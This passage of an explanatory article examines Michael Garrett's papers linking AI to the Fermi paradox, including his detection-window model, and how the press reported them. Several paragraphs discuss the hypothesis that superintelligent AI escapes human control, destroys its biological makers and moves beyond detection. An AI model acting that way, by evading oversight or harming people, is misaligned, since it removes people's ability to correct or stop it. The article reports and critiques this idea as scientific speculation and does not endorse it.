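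None of the April reports appears to include a comment on the paper from an independent scientist, such as a SETI researcher who could have explained what L measures. Gough quoted Hawking, who had died in 2018. The Debrief called the theory "controversial" without naming anyone who disputed it, and supported it with a review by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who had found no evidence that AI can be safely controlled. Yampolskiy's review came out before Garrett's paper and concerns AI on Earth, so it has no bearing on whether AI explains the silence.

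The criticism came from readers. On Slashdot, one commenter asked why we are not meeting alien AIs if AI destroys civilizations. Another pointed out that nuclear weapons could replace AI almost everywhere in the article without changing the argument. A third objected to the word "study", saying that without data such work amounts to "philosophical essays". Centauri Dreams published a detailed discussion of the paper, which also raised doubts about the argument, on 25 October, more than six months after the first reports.

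## What has Garrett said in interviews, and has his view changed?

Garrett appears to have given only one interview about the AI filter when his paper came out, to Leonard David for the website Inside Outer Space. Other reporters quoted the paper, though readers could not always tell. The Debrief introduced one sentence from it with "Garrett forewarns", as if he had said it to a reporter.

Gurbir (2024) interviewed Garrett at greater length that summer, about a month after the essay appeared, in *Episode 115* of the podcast AstrotalkUK. The interview seems to have been about other things. The published list of topics includes gravitational lensing, Brexit and new methods in SETI, but not the AI filter. The list is partial, so the subject may still have come up.

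Garrett told David it was "quite possible" that biological civilisations everywhere underestimate how fast AI progresses, because earlier technologies advanced on such different timescales. In the paper he had called such a misjudgement "probable". He also told David that AI could end all intelligence on Earth, machines included, before anyone had moved off the planet. In the paper's virus scenario, an ASI outlives its makers and so ought to be visible. The version he gave David avoids that difficulty, but he did not say what would destroy the machines.

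Garrett said that if most civilisations last no more than a few centuries, they will "come and go in the Galaxy" without any two existing at the same time. But his own figures imply that they would overlap. With one new civilisation per century, each lasting 300 years, about three would exist at any moment, though too far apart to hold a conversation. He ended by warning that failure to regulate AI "could rob the universe of a conscious presence".

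### A different favourite

Garrett gave a congress talk on the AI filter as late as October 2024. By September 2025 he had written a paper with another explanation for the silence, and a month later he defended it in the Guardian.

The Guardian was reporting on "radical mundanity", a principle that *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) applies to the Fermi paradox. Robin Corbet is an astrophysicist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Landymore summarised the idea and the newspaper's interviews for Futurism in *NASA Scientist Proposes Theory of Alien Civilizations Throughout Milky Way*. Corbet supposes that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, all only a little ahead of us. He compared their technology to an iPhone 42 and ours to an iPhone 17. In his account, they have found no new laws of physics to exploit and cannot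 build structures large enough for us to see. They could send robotic probes to other stars, but this is slow and expensive, and they give up after finding nobody. A powerful beacon does not seem worth the cost to them either.

Garrett liked the "fresh perspective" but doubted the conclusion. "It projects a very human-like apathy on to the rest of the cosmos," he told the Guardian, and he found it hard to believe that all intelligent life would be "so uniformly dull". He leaned towards "a more adventurous explanation", in which machine civilisations develop so fast that they soon "slip beyond our capacity to perceive them". He added, "I hope I'm right, but I could very well be wrong."

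Garrett's objection to uniformity is good, but it also counts against his own proposals. His 2024 proposal works only if nearly every civilisation mishandles AI, and his 2025 proposal only if nearly all of them outgrow the technologies we can detect. Any explanation that allows for many civilisations must account for why so few behave differently.

Garrett took the same position in a March 2026 interview with the University of Manchester's magazine, saying AI "will be a fantastic tool when it comes to understanding our universe". On the Fermi paradox, he said human technology is about 200 years old (a figure unrelated to the lifespan in the 2024 paper), while other planets may have intelligent life that is thousands or millions of years old. He thought it "pretty arrogant" to expect our "stone age technology" to detect something 10,000 years more advanced. The interviewer calls this Garrett's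 favourite theory. The interview does not mention the AI filter.

*Looking at the facts* (University of Manchester, 2026), another article in that issue, prints Garrett's criticism of Corbet in the same words he gave the Guardian, without naming the newspaper, so it isn't evidence that he repeated the criticism in 2026.

### The detection window

The paper behind these remarks, *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), appeared in *Acta Astronautica*, as its predecessor did. In July 2026 Garrett published a shorter version, *SETI's blind spot*, for a symposium.

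The idea goes back to Carl Sagan, who proposed a "communication horizon" in 1973. Sagan thought a civilisation 1,000 years ahead of us might be undetectable, because its technology would be so different from ours and it might have no interest in talking to us. Garrett replaces the fixed 1,000 years with a period that depends on how fast the civilisation's technology improves.

He represents a civilisation's technological level by a single number, K, which grows exponentially:

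K(t) = K₀ × e^(αt)

Here t is time in years, K₀ is the level at the start, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and α is the growth rate per year, which Garrett calls the rate of technological acceleration. Our instruments can detect only technology between two levels. Below Kmin it is too weak or primitive to notice from another star. Above Kmax it relies on physics or media that we do not know how to observe. The detection window, τ_d, is the time a civilisation takes to grow from one level to the other:

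τ_d = (1/α) × ln(Kmax/Kmin)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The starting level K₀ cancels out.

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete, so Kmax/Kmin is 10⁶ and its natural logarithm is about 14. The growth rate α is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, so the window is always about 20 doubling times long.

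| Doubling time | α, per year | Detection window | Detectable civilisations in the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | about 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 0.03 | about 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | about 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | about 20 years | 0.2 |

The two slower rates come from Buckminster Fuller, who estimated that human knowledge doubled about every 100 years until 1900 and about every 25 years by 1950. Garrett chose a doubling time of five years for the early AI era as a rough average across technologies. Computer chips and AI models have improved faster, and much else more slowly. He guesses that a machine civilisation whose ASI keeps improving itself would have a doubling time of a year or less.

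The last column comes from the Drake equation, with τ_d in place of L, the years a civilisation stays able to communicate. Garrett keeps the optimistic values from 2024 for everything else, so

N ≈ 0.01 × τ_d

and a window of 100 to 200 years gives one or two detectable civilisations, exactly as a lifespan of 100 to 200 years did before. But N now counts only the civilisations we could detect. Suppose that each one survives for a million years. At one birth per century, 10,000 of them would be alive at this moment, and we could still detect only one or two. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter" and says that it explains the silence "rather than pointing to rarity or self-destruction".

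He could reuse the equation because it applies whatever the reason a civilisation stops being detectable. The search results also fit both explanations, since both predict an almost empty radio sky. The choice between them depends on what one expects advanced machines to do.

### How good is the model?

K has no unit, and nobody knows how to measure the technological level of a whole civilisation. Fuller was estimating how fast knowledge doubles, and the power or strangeness of a radio transmitter need not double at the same rate. The millionfold range is also a guess, but it affects the window less. If the range were 10¹⁵ instead of 10⁶, the window would be only two and a half times as long.

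However, the window grows only with the logarithm of Kmax. If better instruments raised Kmax a thousandfold, the window would gain ten doublings, so a civilisation that doubles its technology every year would be visible for ten more years. If the model is right, we cannot find the fastest civilisations just by improving our instruments for the kinds of signal it describes.

The shortest windows are also less plausible than they look in the table. Garrett assumes a constant growth rate for each civilisation, and in 2026 he adds that if the rate varies, the formula should use its average over the detectable period. That average depends heavily on the slow early years. A civilisation that makes its first ten doublings at 25 years each and its last ten at one year each is detectable for 260 years, but only ten of those years come from the fast half. On Earth, by Garrett's dates, powerful narrowband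 broadcasts dominated radio emissions from about 1930 to 1990, before modern AI existed. A species that builds radio transmitters before it builds ASI, as we did, cannot have a total window of 20 years. His conclusion barely changes, though, because a window of 60 or 100 years still leaves about one detectable civilisation in the Galaxy.

Earth is also his best example of a civilisation changing its signals. Since 1990 we have moved from a few strong transmitters to billions of weak digital devices that spread their signals over many frequencies, while most searches still look for the older kind. Simulations by Garrett and two colleagues suggest that a more advanced civilisation could still detect the combined signals from Earth's mobile networks and radar. Earth so far shows that a civilisation's signals can change, but there is much weaker evidence that a civilisation eventually becomes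 undetectable.

Garrett discusses several things that could keep the window open:

- Replacing old infrastructure is expensive, so a society may go on using detectable technology long after inventing something better.
- A disaster, a ban on some technologies for safety reasons, or a decision to stop developing could slow growth or halt it.
- Physical limits on energy use and waste heat could cap growth, and delays in sending messages across a large network could limit a superintelligence spread over it.
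- Automatic beacons could keep transmitting for thousands of years after their builders had moved on to other technology.
- An advanced AI might choose to build stronger radio beacons, because narrowband signals stay efficient at any level of technology.

Garrett says his central result still holds despite all this. But the beacons are a more serious problem than he allows, because τ_d, like L, is an average that a few very large values can dominate. If one civilisation in 1,000 left a beacon that ran for a million years, τ_d would grow by 1,000 years and N would rise by ten. Garrett concedes that we might expect to have detected such beacons already.

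Megastructures raise the same difficulty. Garrett advises astronomers to look for waste heat from structures built around stars to collect their energy, and he expects such structures to last for millions of years. This is sensible advice, because any technology that uses energy gives off heat. But if advanced civilisations are as abundant as he suggests and even a few of them build these structures, the infrared searches he cited in 2024 had a chance of finding one. In 2024 he treated the absence of civilisations on that scale as support for a filter that stops them early. He now has to suppose that they rarely build such conspicuous structures, or that the searches have missed them.

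He also recommends searching for broadband radio emission and, more speculatively, for artificial gravitational waves or beams of neutrinos, particles that pass through matter almost unhindered. AI, which he calls "our greatest ally" in the search, would sort through the data for anything that natural processes do not explain.

### Has he changed his mind?

Garrett has changed his view on the cause of the silence. In 2024 he told David that civilisations and their machines may both die within a few hundred years. Since 2025 he has preferred an explanation in which the machines survive, perhaps for "eons", and we fail to notice them. This also answers the objection that a hostile ASI ought to be visible, but it does not explain why such long-lived machines have never come here.

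He has not withdrawn the 2024 paper, however, and the two papers do not contradict each other about the danger to humanity. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett writes that control of AI may prove "elusive", citing the earlier paper, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Bailey's article. In that case, he writes, a post-biological civilisation might go on evolving and expanding by itself, "liberated from its human origins". He does not say what happens to the humans. A civilisation in which an ASI killed its makers and then moved on to technology we cannot detect would fit the new model.

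The paper's ending is gloomier than Garrett's interviews. He predicts that better technology will improve our chances of finding extraterrestrial intelligence, but calls it a "sobering question" whether human intelligence will still be around when that happens. He says we may have to accept that it will be "our intelligent machines, searching for theirs". He also remains concerned about the pace of AI. He says that artificial general intelligence, which would match human abilities, may arrive before the end of the decade, and that superintelligence could follow extremely quickly.

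In 2024 Garrett called for rapid global regulation of AI and more effort to settle other worlds. Neither of the later papers includes these recommendations, and the 2025 paper mentions a moratorium on dangerous technology only as something that might keep a civilisation visible for longer. The 2026 paper does not cite the AI filter and leaves out the question about human survival. It ends by describing the new view as "not a counsel of despair". Both papers are about how to search for aliens, so the omissions don't prove that he has dropped his earlier recommendations. He does not explain in the papers or the interviews why he came to prefer the new explanation.

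### How the press covered the newer idea

*Extraterrestrial Civilizations' Communication Undetectable for Too Short a Time?*, from the German technology site heise, calls the new theory "significantly more optimistic" than the one Garrett had proposed a year and a half earlier. That is fair about the survival of civilisations, though perhaps not about the survival of their biological members. The article also overstates the older claim, saying that ASI "always" destroys biological civilisations, as if by natural law, whereas Garrett had offered a hypothesis about almost all of them. The English headline, on a page translated from German with technical assistance, reverses Garrett's new idea, which is that the signals are *detectable* for too short a time.

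Other reports treated the 2025 paper as a new idea. In Universe Today's *Alien Civilizations May Only Be Detectable For A Cosmic Blink*, the astrophysicist Brian Koberlein asks, "What if the reason we haven't detected aliens is because of AI?" He presents this as an alternative to "the usual ideas", among which he lists self-destruction. The same site had published what seems to be the earliest report on Garrett's AI filter, but Koberlein does not mention it. David's Inside Outer Space article on the 2025 paper does not mention the warnings Garrett gave him in 2024. Landymore contrasts Garrett with Corbet, but not with Garrett's own earlier paper.

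There is no deadline for humanity in any of these reports, although the 2025 paper includes the same figure of 100 to 200 years that led to the 2024 headlines.
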